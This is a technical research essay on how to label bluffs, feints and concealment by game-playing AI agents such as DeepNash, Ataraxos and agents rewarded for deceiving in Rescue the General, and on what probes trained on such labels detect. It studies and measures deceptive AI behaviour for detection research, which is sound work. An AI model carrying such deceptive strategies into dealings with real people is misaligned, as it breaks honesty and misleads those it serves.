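Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested deceptive movement on people. Their planner assumes an observer who expects the agent to take a fairly efficient route and updates its beliefs about the goal as the agent moves. The planner then chooses the path with the lowest total cost, and the cost of each position depends on the kind of deception wanted. For exaggeration, in which the agent seems to head for a decoy, it is

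1 + P(true goal) − P(most likely false goal).

The cost for ambiguity is the sum of the differences in probability between every pair of goals, counting each pair twice. Three examples with one true goal and two false ones show that the two costs favour different beliefs.

| Observer's probabilities (true, false, false) | Exaggeration cost | Ambiguity cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
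| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 4 |

Savas and colleagues tested only exaggeration on people. Their study showed 240 raters an agent crossing a grid with obstacles and four possible goals. The paths came from three methods: the new planner, a rule from Masters and Sardina that visits a decoy before the true goal, and a method from Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa that improves a path through small local changes. Each rater saw one path up to one of four points along it, which made 12 conditions with 20 raters in each. Raters guessed the agent's goal, rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and named the second most likely goal.

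The study used three measures of deception: whether raters' first guess at the true goal was wrong, how confident they were in wrong guesses, and whether both their guesses were wrong. The new planner did significantly better than the decoy-first rule on all three measures, but significantly better than the local method only on the third.

The new planner's win over the decoy-first rule means less than it seems to, because in this grid the rule produced the same non-deceptive path as the baseline, the shortest route to the true goal. An earlier study with 320 raters and two possible goals tested the rule more fairly. In that study, both the rule and the new planner misled people significantly more than the local method or the shortest path did. The new planner caused about ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest path and twice as many as the local method.

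Showing that a path misled raters requires comparing it with other paths, much as Sobel's definition compares a message with its alternatives. A wrong guess alone isn't enough, because a rater guessing at random among four goals would get the first guess wrong 75% of the time and miss with both guesses half the time. With 20 raters in each condition, the share of wrong guesses in any one condition has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The results are good evidence about which methods mislead people on average, but a labeller couldn't use them to score individual steps.

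### Disguised pieces in Stratego

Stratego's best-known deceptions concern rank, which the game state records. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. When two pieces meet, both players see their ranks and the weaker piece comes off the board. The Spy is the weakest movable piece, but it captures the strongest, the 10, if it attacks first.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate DeepNash's bluffing with matches against people on Gravon, an online games site. In one match, DeepNash used a Scout, which is a 2, to chase an opponent's 8 as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent led the Scout past a Spy, attacked it with the Spy, and lost the Spy. In another, DeepNash moved its real 10, and the opponent took it for a weaker piece and lost an 8 attacking it. In a third, DeepNash brought a Scout close to the opponent's 10, where it looked like a Spy. This helped DeepNash capture a 5 with its 7 a few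 moves later.

The first of these is easy to label. Suppose, for illustration, that the chasing piece is equally likely to be the 10 or any of four Scouts, and that DeepNash always chases if it is the 10 but only 10% of the time if it is a Scout. By Bayes' rule, the chase lowers the probability that the piece is a Scout from 0.8 to 0.29, so chasing with a Scout misleads the opponent. It is also a feint, because it threatens a capture that a Scout cannot make.

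Moving the 10 is harder to label. If DeepNash makes that move more often with its 10 than with weaker pieces, an observer who knew its policy would correctly think the 10 more likely after seeing the move. The opponent was wrong because they expected a bluff. The move would then count as deceptive for the opponent but not for the observer.

DeepNash also gained from keeping ranks hidden. In one match it had lost a 7 and an 8 and was behind in material, but none of its remaining pieces had been revealed and only two had moved, while the positions of the opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s were known. Its network estimated a winning chance of about 70%, and it won. In another match it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but its policy gave that move zero probability and split the probability among three others. Perolat and colleagues think this was probably because the capture would have revealed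 the 9. Sobel mentions a model by Anderson and Smith in which an informed player faces the same choice between using private information now and keeping it hidden for later.

Lopatka writes in *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* that DeepNash "purposefully" left some pieces unmoved. The network's estimate shows that it valued the position, but a piece can also stay still because another move was better. Leaving a piece unmoved mainly conceals its identity, though it can also mislead slightly. Suppose a piece is equally likely to be a bomb, which can never move, or a 9 that has an 80% chance of staying put over the next few turns. If it hasn't moved by then, the probability that it is a bomb has risen from 0.5 to about 0.56.

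These are all single matches that Perolat and colleagues chose to illustrate what DeepNash can do. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked matches on Gravon, but that record doesn't measure how often it bluffed. Measuring that would require applying a rule for recognising bluffs to every match, including those where the bluff failed or the opponent ignored it.

### Reported feints in other games

Writers on AI deception have credited AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, with feints, moving troops toward one place before attacking another. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a game with plenty of room for feints. Players have imperfect information and take thousands of actions in about ten minutes, and no strategy beats all the others. But these features of the game are not evidence that AlphaStar planned any particular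 feint. A recording may show troops turning back without showing whether AlphaStar had planned the retreat when it sent them out.

Obscuro is a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which each player sees only part of the board. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) explain that some earlier methods made pessimistic assumptions, such as that the opponent could see everything. A program cannot bluff an opponent who it assumes sees everything. Obscuro instead reasons about what the opponent might believe, which makes bluffing possible. It scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program, but that score measures its strength, not how often it bluffs.

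Obscuro also limits its randomness. It randomizes only when it evaluates its strategy as safe, and then chooses among at most three moves, those to which its search assigns the highest probability. A labeller should therefore compute beliefs from this restricted policy, because Obscuro may never play a rare bluff that appears in the search's raw output.

The evidence from Generals.io is similar. Straka and colleagues mention feints and sending an army through the fog to strike an undefended base from behind, but only as moves the rules allow. Their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, which again measures strength. Counting feints should be feasible, because their simulator reproduced every cell on every turn of 10,000 recorded games, but someone would first need to decide which marches were feints.

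### Fixing the plan

Suppose an agent marches an army west, turns round, and attacks in the east. Before the march, the opponent thinks the two targets are equally likely. After seeing the march, it lowers its probability of an eastern attack to 20%. Whether the march misled the opponent depends on what the agent was planning, and there are at least three ways to determine that.

The simplest way to label a feint is to look at what the agent later does. The researchers who probed a Sokoban network for plans took their labels from the agent's later moves, which works well in a puzzle with no opponent and no hidden information. But in a war game, an agent may set out to attack the west, discover a large garrison there, and attack the east instead. This method would wrongly label the march west as a feint. It would also miss a real feint toward the west if the opponent left the west undefended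 and the agent attacked there after all.

A second method is to forecast what the policy will probably do next. The researcher resets the game to the moment of the march, lets the agent play on many times, and counts how often it attacks each side. The march is misleading if it moves the opponent's belief away from this forecast.

The third method is to assign the agent a target before the game, as Savas and colleagues did. The table applies all three methods to agents that march west and then attack in the east. The forecasts are invented for the example.

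| Agent | Forecast of an eastern attack | Label from later attack | Label from forecast | Label from assigned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to attack east all along | 95% | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive (target: east) |
| Meant to attack west, then met the garrison | 20% | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive (target: west) |
| Had not decided | 50% | Deceptive | Deceptive | No label (no target) |

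For the undecided agent, a label based on the forecast is the same wherever the attack lands, because the march made the opponent too confident of a western attack when the chances were even. A label based on the later attack would depend on chance, with the march counted as deceptive if the army ended up in the east and honest if it continued west.

Forecasting is the best of the three for agents trained only to win, but it is easy to get wrong. If each replay starts from the true state of the game, the garrison is always there, so the agent always finds it and turns back. The forecast of an eastern attack then approaches 100%, and the change of mind looks like a feint again. To avoid this, the researcher has to randomly choose the opponent's hidden forces for each replay from the possibilities that fit what the agent had seen.

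Plans can also depend on the opponent's reaction. An agent marching west might attack in the east if the defenders move west to meet it, and continue west if they don't. A single forecast would average over both cases and might give an attack on either side a 50% chance, hiding a definite plan. A labeller could make a separate forecast for each likely response. The march would then be misleading if it made the defenders expect an attack in the west and move there, when the agent would attack in the west only if they stayed away.

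Assigning a target avoids these problems but changes the agent. A network trained to attack an assigned flank may use feints differently from one trained simply to win, or not use them at all. Liu and Peng's *Feint Behaviors and Strategies* goes further and builds the plan into the program. In its simulated boxing game, a feint is an unfinished attack that joins part of a punch to a matching withdrawal. The program first chooses the blow to land, then searches backwards for a feint that leaves the boxer in position to deliver it. Every feint therefore comes with a record of its intended follow-up, which is ideal for labelling. But a programmer designed these feints, and a probe that learned to recognise them might not recognise feints that another agent discovered through training.

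Agents that search ahead may keep a record of their forecasts. Obscuro, for example, keeps part of its search from the previous turn, including possible future positions and its calculations about them. A researcher could read a forecast from this record without replaying the game, but the forecast would not be a commitment, because Obscuro recalculates its strategy every turn. DeepNash does no search, so a researcher would have to let it play on to get its forecasts.

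## Whose beliefs the label should record

A label based on beliefs depends on whose beliefs it records. In the one-bet game, the equilibrium player 2 knows how often player 1 bluffs, but other observers would interpret the same bet differently. If an observer expects player 1 to bet a queen with probability y and an ace with probability z, its probability for the queen after a bet should be y/(y + z). The table applies this formula to four observers who all start with a probability of 1/2 for the queen.

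| What the observer expects | Probability of the queen after a queen's bet | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Queens never bet, aces always do | 0 | −1/2 |
| Queens bet half the time, aces always (equilibrium) | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Queens and aces always bet | 1/2 | 0 |
| Queens always bet, aces half the time | 2/3 | +1/6 |

The bet misleads any observer who expects player 1 to bet less often with queens than with aces. It informs any observer who expects the opposite, perhaps because they have heard that the player likes to trap with strong hands. The same bet can therefore be a complete deception, a mild one, no deception or a helpful hint, so a labeller has to say which observer the label is about.

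### Calculating beliefs exactly

In a small game, a labeller can apply Bayes' rule directly. This works for mistaken observers too, because the labeller can replace player 1's real policy with whatever policy the observer expects.

The computation required grows with the number of hidden possibilities. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* that an exact update requires the other player's policy and a sum over every history that fits what the observer has seen. In Texas hold'em, that means working out what the policy would have done with each of up to 1,326 hands. In Stratego, a computer that checked ten million starting arrangements a second would need about 3 × 10^18 years to check them all.

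An observer that uses only the rules needs much less computation. Muglich and colleagues call its beliefs "grounded", because they reflect only what the rules imply about the hidden facts, not what a player might mean by an action. In Stratego, a grounded observer rules out a bomb once a piece has moved, but its beliefs don't depend on how boldly the piece advances. In the one-bet game, its belief stays at 1/2 whatever player 1 does, so no bluff could mislead it. Its beliefs are more useful for comparison, since the difference between them and a better observer's beliefs shows how much the better observer infers from the agent's style of play.

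### Belief networks

A neural network can learn to estimate beliefs that would take too long to calculate exactly. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, did this for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Their network predicts a player's own hand from the history of the game, one card at a time, from oldest to newest. Using these predictions to search for better moves gave 55% to 91% of the benefit of searching with exact beliefs, with 1/36 to 1/5 of the computation. The method also worked with hands of six and seven cards, where calculating exact beliefs would have taken too much computation.

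Ataraxos, the Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues, applies the same idea to a far larger number of possibilities. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and finished with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Ataraxos has three main parts:

- Two networks trained by self-play, one to arrange the 40 pieces and one to move them.
- A belief network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces.
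- A search that samples possible arrangements from the belief network, plays out each candidate move under them for 40 turns, and adjusts the move network's choice in favour of moves that did well.

Sokota and colleagues trained the belief network after the other two were finished. It received every position from a stream of self-play games, along with everything the player to move could know. It learned to give high probability to the true types of the opponent's hidden pieces, which the simulator records. The network has 57.1 million parameters and took four days to train on four graphics processors. Training the whole system would have cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices.

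A network like this could serve as a reference observer. Both sides in self-play use the same networks, so a researcher could run the belief network from the opponent's side of the board. If Ataraxos advanced a Scout as though it were a strong piece, the researcher would run the network on what the opponent could see before the move, and then on what the opponent could see after it. The label would be the change in the probability that the piece is a Scout. The observer would also stay the same whoever Ataraxos was playing, because Sokota and colleagues designed the network to approximate what a player should believe about an opponent who follows the self-play policy.

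The network predicts pieces one at a time, each prediction depending on the earlier ones, so the simplest way to estimate the probability for one piece is to sample many complete arrangements and count. With 1,000 samples, a probability near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.014, which is large enough to hide a small bluff.

The observer's accuracy also depends on who is playing. Hu and colleagues warn that a learned belief model is accurate only when the other players follow the policy it was trained on, so they let only one player search. Ataraxos searches before every move, so its play differs somewhat from the self-play games used to train its belief network. The difference may be small, because a penalty in the search keeps its choices close to the move network's. In Hanabi, Sokota and colleagues increased the number of players searching at once, and the team's score rose with each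 increase. This suggests that the quality of play holds up, but it doesn't measure the error in the beliefs.

Playing strength is generally a poor guide to the accuracy of an agent's beliefs. In Stratego, Ataraxos was rated 2,218 with the learned beliefs, 2,148 with beliefs that assumed random play, and 2,095 with no search. The 95% intervals for the first two overlap slightly. A network can also predict most pieces well but be wrong about a bluff that comes up once in a thousand games, the kind of move that matters most to a labeller. A more direct check would be to collect the positions that follow a suspected bluff and see whether pieces the network gives a 30% chance of being Scouts are Scouts about 30% of the time.

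Finally, an observer trained on one agent's self-play may be a poor model of anyone else. People who played Ataraxos noticed that it uses some bluffs that humans consider much too risky. A human who thinks nobody would try such a bluff is like the observer who expects players never to bet with a queen. The belief network was trained on games that included these bluffs, so labels based on its beliefs would understate how badly the bluffs mislead people.

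Muglich and colleagues tested a remedy for this in Hanabi, where separately trained agents develop private conventions. A hint about green cards might mean "play your rightmost card" to one pair of agents but not to another. Thirteen such agents averaged about 24 points out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves, but only about 6 when paired with one another. Belief networks trained on 6 or 12 agents predicted the hidden cards in an unfamiliar agent's games almost as well as a network trained on that agent. Used for labelling, such a network would resemble an opponent who has met many styles of play but not this particular player.

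### The opponent's actual beliefs

None of these methods gives the actual opponent's beliefs. If the opponent is a neural network, a researcher could try to read them from its activations. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give some reason to think this could work. They trained networks with memory on maze and navigation tasks in which the agent saw only part of its situation, and measured how much information the memory carried about the correct Bayesian belief. That amount grew during training, although the networks were not explicitly trained to represent beliefs.

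This held only for facts that mattered to the agent's decisions, and information about other facts faded during training. A poker network that can only call or fold may therefore retain information about whether its hand is likely to win but not about which exact card it is facing. The labeller could then recover the network's belief about its chances of winning, but not its belief about the card.

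A probe on the opponent might also recover information the opponent doesn't use. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) trains probes on language models to predict private cards, hidden roles and opponents' strategies, and distinguishes these "internal beliefs" from the actions that should follow from them. If a probe on player 2 finds strong signs of a queen but player 2 folds, it is hard to tell whether player 2 believed it was facing a queen.

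The opponent's actions provide a rough check. Calling earns player 2 more than folding only if the probability of a queen is above 1/3, so a call suggests a belief of at least 1/3 and a fold suggests one of at most 1/3. But the labeller cannot tell from a call whether the belief was 0.4 or 0.9, and the check assumes that player 2 acts sensibly on its beliefs.

Researchers can ask agents that use language what they believe. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, a tool for the party game Mafia that asks each agent after every public statement what roles it thinks the others have. The tool questions a copy of the agent's context, so the answer can't affect the game, and compares the answer with the true roles. A researcher could do something similar for a network without language by training an extra output to predict its opponent's hidden facts, without letting that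 training change the rest of the network. The result would still be a prediction read from the network, with the same doubt about whether the network uses it.

A human player cannot be copied in mid-game and questioned separately. Stopping a match to ask what someone believes about a piece may make them suspicious of it, and asking afterwards lets hindsight affect the answer. Savas and colleagues avoided both problems by showing recorded paths to people who weren't playing, but they needed hundreds of raters. Human beliefs also change with experience. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, and he had three weeks and 20 games to learn how it played, so a bluff that fooled him in the first game might not have fooled him in the last. Human judgements therefore seem more useful for checking a sample of computed labels than for producing a whole training set.

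### Rescue the General

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, had agents estimate each other's beliefs as they trained. Their game, Rescue the General, takes place on a grid. In the main scenario, four blue soldiers know where a general is and try to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find and shoot the general. One green player, a lumberjack, earns points by harvesting trees and isn't affected by what happens to the general. Red can see which team nearby players belong to, but blue and green can't, even when those players are on their own team. Players can only move and shoot, so blue has to work out who is who from behaviour.

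Aitchison and colleagues measure how much an action gives away with a Bayes factor,

ρ = π\*(a | h) / Σ π_z(a | h) P(z),

where the sum runs over the roles z. Here π_z(a | h) is the probability that a player with role z takes action a in circumstances h, π\* is the same probability for the player's true role, and P(z) is the probability the observer gave to role z beforehand. The observer multiplies its probability for the true role by ρ. Their method is Bayesian Belief Manipulation, so a deceptive agent receives a bonus of −ln ρ, which is positive when the action makes its true role look less likely.

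For the queen's bet, the "role" is the card. A queen bets with probability 1/2, and the average betting probability over both cards is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, so ρ is 2/3.

| Action | Probability with the true card | Average over both cards | ρ | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, bet | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | +0.41 |
| Ace, bet | 1 | 3/4 | 4/3 | −0.29 |
| Queen, check | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | −0.69 |

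These figures are for the equilibrium observer. The bonus is 0 for an observer who expects the player always to bet with a queen (ρ = 1) and infinite for one who expects the player never to do so (ρ = 0). Aitchison and colleagues limited bonuses to between −20 and 20. Even so, a bonus of 20 is worth about 49 ordinary bluffs, so a few observers with extreme expectations could dominate an average.

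The formula also suggests a less noisy way to label moves in Stratego. A researcher could sample arrangements from the belief network once, before the move, and estimate how likely the agent would have been to make that move with each arrangement. For 1,000 arrangements, this would take about 21 minutes of processor time with Ataraxos's full search, but a few seconds with the move network alone.

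The circumstances h are harder to pin down than in poker, because players see different parts of the map. If red shoots towards the general, the shot reveals red's role if blue knows that red can see the general, but it may reveal little if blue doesn't know the general is there. Red therefore has to estimate what blue thinks red can see. To make such estimates, each agent had a second network that predicted the other players' roles and actions, and what those players were predicting about the agent. During training, Aitchison and colleagues could compare the network's guesses about other players' predictions with the actual predictions. They discarded the second network after training, and the network that chose the agent's moves never received its output.

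The method assumes that observers use Bayes' rule and know how each role behaves. Aitchison and colleagues acknowledge that their agents don't explicitly use Bayes' rule, but found the assumption useful in practice.

They trained two groups of agents, with four runs in each. In one group, red received the deception bonus, which made up roughly a quarter of its reward, and in the other, no player received it. By the end, blue players gave an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles when red was rewarded for deception, and 0.707 when it was not. A blue player who went only by the number of players on each team would have averaged 0.659.

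Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing, but the evidence is weak. The 95% intervals, about 0.54 to 0.70 and 0.64 to 0.78, overlap and both include 0.659. The averages are also geometric, so a few confident mistakes can pull them down sharply. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.68 but a geometric average of 0.29. The figures also cover all the players' roles, not just red's.

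If blue really did worse than counting, ordinary bluffing can't fully explain it. On this kind of average, an observer who knew every role's policy and used Bayes' rule would do at least as well as one who only counted. Blue must then have reasoned badly about the evidence, so this would be deception even by Ettinger and Jehiel's stricter standard.

Deception improved red's results only slightly. A win is worth 10 points and a loss −10, and red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21. The difference appeared only at the end of training. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but ended up doing equally well. Red players that received no bonus did not learn to deceive, either because deception helps little in this scenario or because a useful form of it is hard to discover.

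### Were the green players deceptive?

Aitchison and colleagues recorded the bonus each player would have earned, including players who never received one. Blue acted honestly throughout because it needed to find its teammates. Green also began honestly, but its score showed increasing deception during training, although it was never rewarded for deceiving. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was pretending to be green, which made blue hostile to any player that looked green, so green had to look like something else to survive.

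That explanation is plausible, but the score alone doesn't establish it, because green's score also depends on how the other roles behave. If red starts harvesting trees, doing so becomes weaker evidence of being green. The Bayes factor for a green player at a tree then falls towards 1 and its bonus rises towards 0, even if green has changed nothing.

A rise above zero would need another explanation, because a role's average bonus can't be positive if the observer is right about the policies and circumstances. A green player with a positive average would have behaved in ways that the estimated observers did not expect of green. That might be because green was misleading them, or because the network that estimated their beliefs was inaccurate.

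Even if green misled blue about its role, it may have helped blue with its main decision, which is whether to shoot. Suppose a blue player thinks a stranger is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. The stranger is green but walks with the blue soldiers, which changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.85. The probability of green, the true role, has halved, so the action scores as deceptive. But the probability that the stranger is not red, which matters more for deciding whether to shoot, has risen from 0.8 to 0.95.

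Aitchison and colleagues' explanation is testable. It should apply mainly to the runs where red received the bonus, because red did not learn to deceive in the others. If green's score rose just as much in both groups, something else caused the rise. A researcher could also retrain green among blue players that ignore how others behave. If green still avoided looking green, it wasn't doing so to influence blue. Until someone runs such tests, green's score is best read as a sign that its role had become harder to recognise.

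### Success and attempt

An agent can try to deceive its opponent and fail. Whether it tried depends on what it expected the opponent to believe, while its success depends on what the actual opponent believed.

A second game from Alon and colleagues separates the two. A row player and a column player play 12 rounds of one of two games, chosen at random. In the simplest case, the row player knows which game it is. The payoffs stay hidden until the end, so the column player has to infer the game from the row player's moves. Each number is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses.

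| Game and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player, which assumes that the column player picks at random, prefers the top row in game 1 and the bottom row in game 2. A more sophisticated row player can open with the bottom row in game 1. A column player that expects a simple opponent then concludes that this is game 2, chooses left and loses 4. A column player that reasons more deeply expects this trick, correctly concludes that this is game 1, chooses right and gains 2.

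The row player opens the same way in both matches. If the label records the actual opponent's beliefs, the opening is deceptive against the first column player and informative against the second. But this row player always assumes it is facing the simpler kind of column player, so the opening is deceptive in both matches if the label records the row player's own model of its opponent, although the attempt to deceive failed in the second.

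An agent can also deceive an opponent without trying to. The human who mistook DeepNash's real 10 for a weaker piece was misled, but nothing suggests that DeepNash's play relied on that mistake.

Alon and colleagues' row player contains an explicit model of its opponent, so a researcher can look up what the player expected. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes learning such models with neural networks, including an agent's beliefs about what others believe about its own beliefs. Most game-playing agents have no explicit model of this kind. Ataraxos comes fairly close, because its search uses its own move network to simulate the opponent's replies. Since it plans against a copy of itself, a belief network trained on self-play is a reasonable stand-in for what that opponent would believe. For an agent that does no search, the copies it trained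 against are still the best available guess at the opponent, but the agent may not represent any opponent's beliefs. Even when an agent's model predicts that a move will mislead, the agent may have chosen the move for another reason.

When an agent has several opponents, its action needs a separate label for each one. Aitchison and colleagues add up the bonuses for all the observers, so an action that misleads one and informs another equally strongly scores zero. Sane and colleagues can track a separate belief for each observer. In games where players see much the same things, they use the agent's own view in place of everyone else's. In Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties, they trained a network to estimate what each observer thinks the agent can see. In Rescue the General, a labeller who used the agent's own view would make the mistake in the shooting example and treat red's shot as a giveaway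 even when blue did not know the general was there.

They also criticise the Bayes-factor bonus for looking only one step ahead. This limitation is serious for training but less serious for labelling. The bonuses are logarithms, so if the observer updates by Bayes' rule, their sum over a whole game is the total change in its belief. However, the one-step label misses an honest move made to earn trust for a later lie, because that move brings the observer closer to the truth at the time.

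In self-play, the agent's opponent is a copy of itself, which is also the opponent it trained to face. Labels for attempted deception and successful deception will then usually agree, so a researcher can't tell from self-play data alone which of the two a probe has learned. To separate them, the researcher would need games against opponents the agent didn't train for, such as people, weaker programs that are easily deceived, and stronger programs that detect the deception.

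## What a probe trained on these labels detects

Probes can recover a good deal about a card game from a network's activations. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network built like GPT-2, an early language model, on records of more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. The network learned to fill in missing entries in the records but never played for chips itself. A linear probe on its activations correctly identified the category of a hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, about 80% of the time, and a probe with an extra nonlinear layer did so about 98% of the time. A nonlinear probe also predicted equity, a hand's chance of winning, with a correlation of 0.59, so it accounted for about a third of the variation.

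The probes may be computing some of this themselves. The category of a hand follows from the visible cards, so a flexible probe could compute it from a network that had only stored the cards. That would fit with the linear probe doing worse, and with equity being easiest to predict from the early layers, which are closest to the input.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* used linear probes on language models to predict an opponent's private card in a version of Kuhn poker enlarged to three players and 20 cards. The probes predicted the card more accurately than the models did when asked. The study also trained equally simple predictors on the raw information in the prompt, to check whether the models had added anything to it. In repeated matrix games, these predictors nearly matched the probes at estimating how often an opponent chose each action, but they stayed near chance on harder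 questions, such as which type of opponent the model faced.

The closest work on agents without language is about cooperation. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks between them. A linear probe on one agent's activations predicted another agent's final landmark with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. The probe was more accurate on activations than on the agent's raw observations. But the agents shared a goal, so none had a reason to mislead the others.

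No published study appears to have trained a probe on bluff, feint or concealment labels in an agent that plays without language. Some work comes near:

- *Play Imperfect Information Games against Neural Networks*, a public demonstration, displayed a network's estimate of the chance that its human opponent was bluffing. That concerns the opponent's bluffs, not the network's own.
- Začiragić and colleagues labelled bluffs in Leduc hold'em, with the errors already described, but used the labels to analyse logged play.
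- *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a game in which a team knows which landmark is the target and an adversary has to infer it from the team's movements. It would suit a probe for concealment, because the simulator records the target.

We therefore have to work out what such a probe would detect mostly by analysis. Even in the one-bet game, a good score can mislead us in several ways.

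### Reading the card and the action

Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

In the one-bet game, the positive example is a bet with a queen. If a queen counts as 1 and an ace as 0, and a bet counts as 1 and a check as 0, the sum of card and action is 2 for a bet with a queen and 1 for either a bet with an ace or a check with a queen. A linear probe can compute this sum from any activations that carry the card and the action, so it will reach an AUROC of 1 without using any information about player 2.

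The same probe could learn almost any other label. The three moves that occur in equilibrium correspond to three corners of a square, and a weighted sum can separate any one corner from the other two. A probe for "ace and bet" would therefore work just as well as the probe for bluffing.

A more sophisticated definition of deception doesn't remove the shortcut, because once the policies are fixed, the drop in player 2's belief and the charade test both depend only on the card and the action. In a larger game the dependence is more complicated, so success with a simple probe is more informative. A comparison probe on the raw game state, like the one Bush and colleagues fitted to the Sokoban board, gives some idea of how much more. In the one-bet game, the comparison probe would also score 1, so a probe on the activations could not do better.

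A probe can also score well by exploiting lopsided labels. Under standard training, the agents studied by Matiisen and colleagues came to favour particular landmarks. In one run, an agent finished at the same landmark in 99% of the episodes where the team covered all three, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly by always naming that landmark. For their main probing results, the researchers therefore used agents trained with their order shuffled in every episode, which removed the preference. Bluffs raise the same problem because they are usually rare. If 5% of decisions are bluffs, a probe that never predicts one is right 95% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem because a constant answer scores only 0.5.

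### Before the action

To detect a bluff in advance, a probe must use activations recorded before the action is chosen. The network outputs only a probability for each action, and a random number generator outside the network then picks one. When the agent holds a queen, the activations are the same whether it goes on to bet or check, so the probe's training data contains the same input with both labels.

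A typical four deals contain two aces that bet, one queen that bets and one queen that checks. The betting queen is the only positive example. A probe that reads the card perfectly ranks it above both aces and ties it with the checking queen, so

AUROC = (1 + 1 + ½) / 3 = 5/6.

If the researcher tests the probe on queens alone, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 1/2. No probe on these activations can beat either figure, because they do not distinguish one queen from the other.

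The ceiling also moves with the policy. If the agent bets a share x of its queens, the same calculation gives

AUROC = (3 − x) / (2(2 − x)),

which rises from about 3/4 when bluffs are very rare to 1 when the agent bets every queen. A researcher comparing two networks could easily conclude that one represents its bluffs more clearly, when it only bluffs more often.

A better target for the probe is the policy's probability of bluffing, which is 1/2 for every queen and 0 for every ace. In a sense, an ordinary probe already aims at this. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, list the best possible prediction under several training objectives. For the logistic objective, which most linear probes use, it is

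log [η / (1 − η)],

where η is the probability that an input has a positive label. With enough data and enough flexibility, a probe trained on sampled bets would therefore come to give each queen a probability of 1/2. Training on the policy's probability gets there without the sampling noise. It also makes the test fairer, because a perfect probe can now match its target exactly instead of stopping at 5/6.

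Reading the probability of a bluff directly from the policy network helps most in large games, where positions seldom repeat. If an agent would bluff 1% of the time in some Stratego position, a researcher would need 100 visits to that position, on average, to see one bluff, but can read the 1% from the network immediately. Researchers who study language models have to estimate such probabilities by sampling. *The Point of No Return* fixes a model's written reasoning up to a given sentence, samples 50 continuations, and counts how many end in deception. With 50 samples, the standard error can be as high as 7 percentage points. The estimated rates often stay flat for many sentences and then jump. Tracking the policy's probability of a feint from move to move in a long game could reveal similar jumps with much less computation.

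Changing the target still leaves the shortcut. The network outputs the probability of betting, so a probe near the last layer could recover the probability of a bluff from that output and the card.

### Wrong labels

In any game too large for exact calculation, some of the labels will be wrong. Suppose that half the examples are deceptive and that each label has a chance e of being flipped at random. To measure AUROC, a researcher draws one example labelled deceptive and one labelled honest:

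- With probability (1 − e)², both labels are right, and the probe ranks the pair correctly with its true AUROC, A.
- With probability e², both are wrong, and the ranking counts as correct with probability 1 − A.
- With probability 2e(1 − e), one is wrong. Both examples then come from the same class, so the ranking is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = A(1 − 2e) + e.

With 10% of labels flipped, a perfect probe scores a measured AUROC of 0.90, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74. Applying the formula in reverse gives a true AUROC of 0.90 for a measured 0.82.

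Bluffs are rarely half the data, and the damage grows as they become scarcer. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove the general version,

measured AUROC = (1 − α − β)A + (α + β)/2,

where α is the share of "deceptive" labels that are wrong and β is the share of "honest" labels that are wrong. If 50 decisions in 1,000 are bluffs and 10% of labels flip, then 45 bluffs keep their label, but 95 honest decisions acquire it too. About 68% of the "deceptive" labels are then wrong.

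| Share of decisions that are bluffs | Measured AUROC of a perfect probe | Measured AUROC of a probe whose true AUROC is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.59 |

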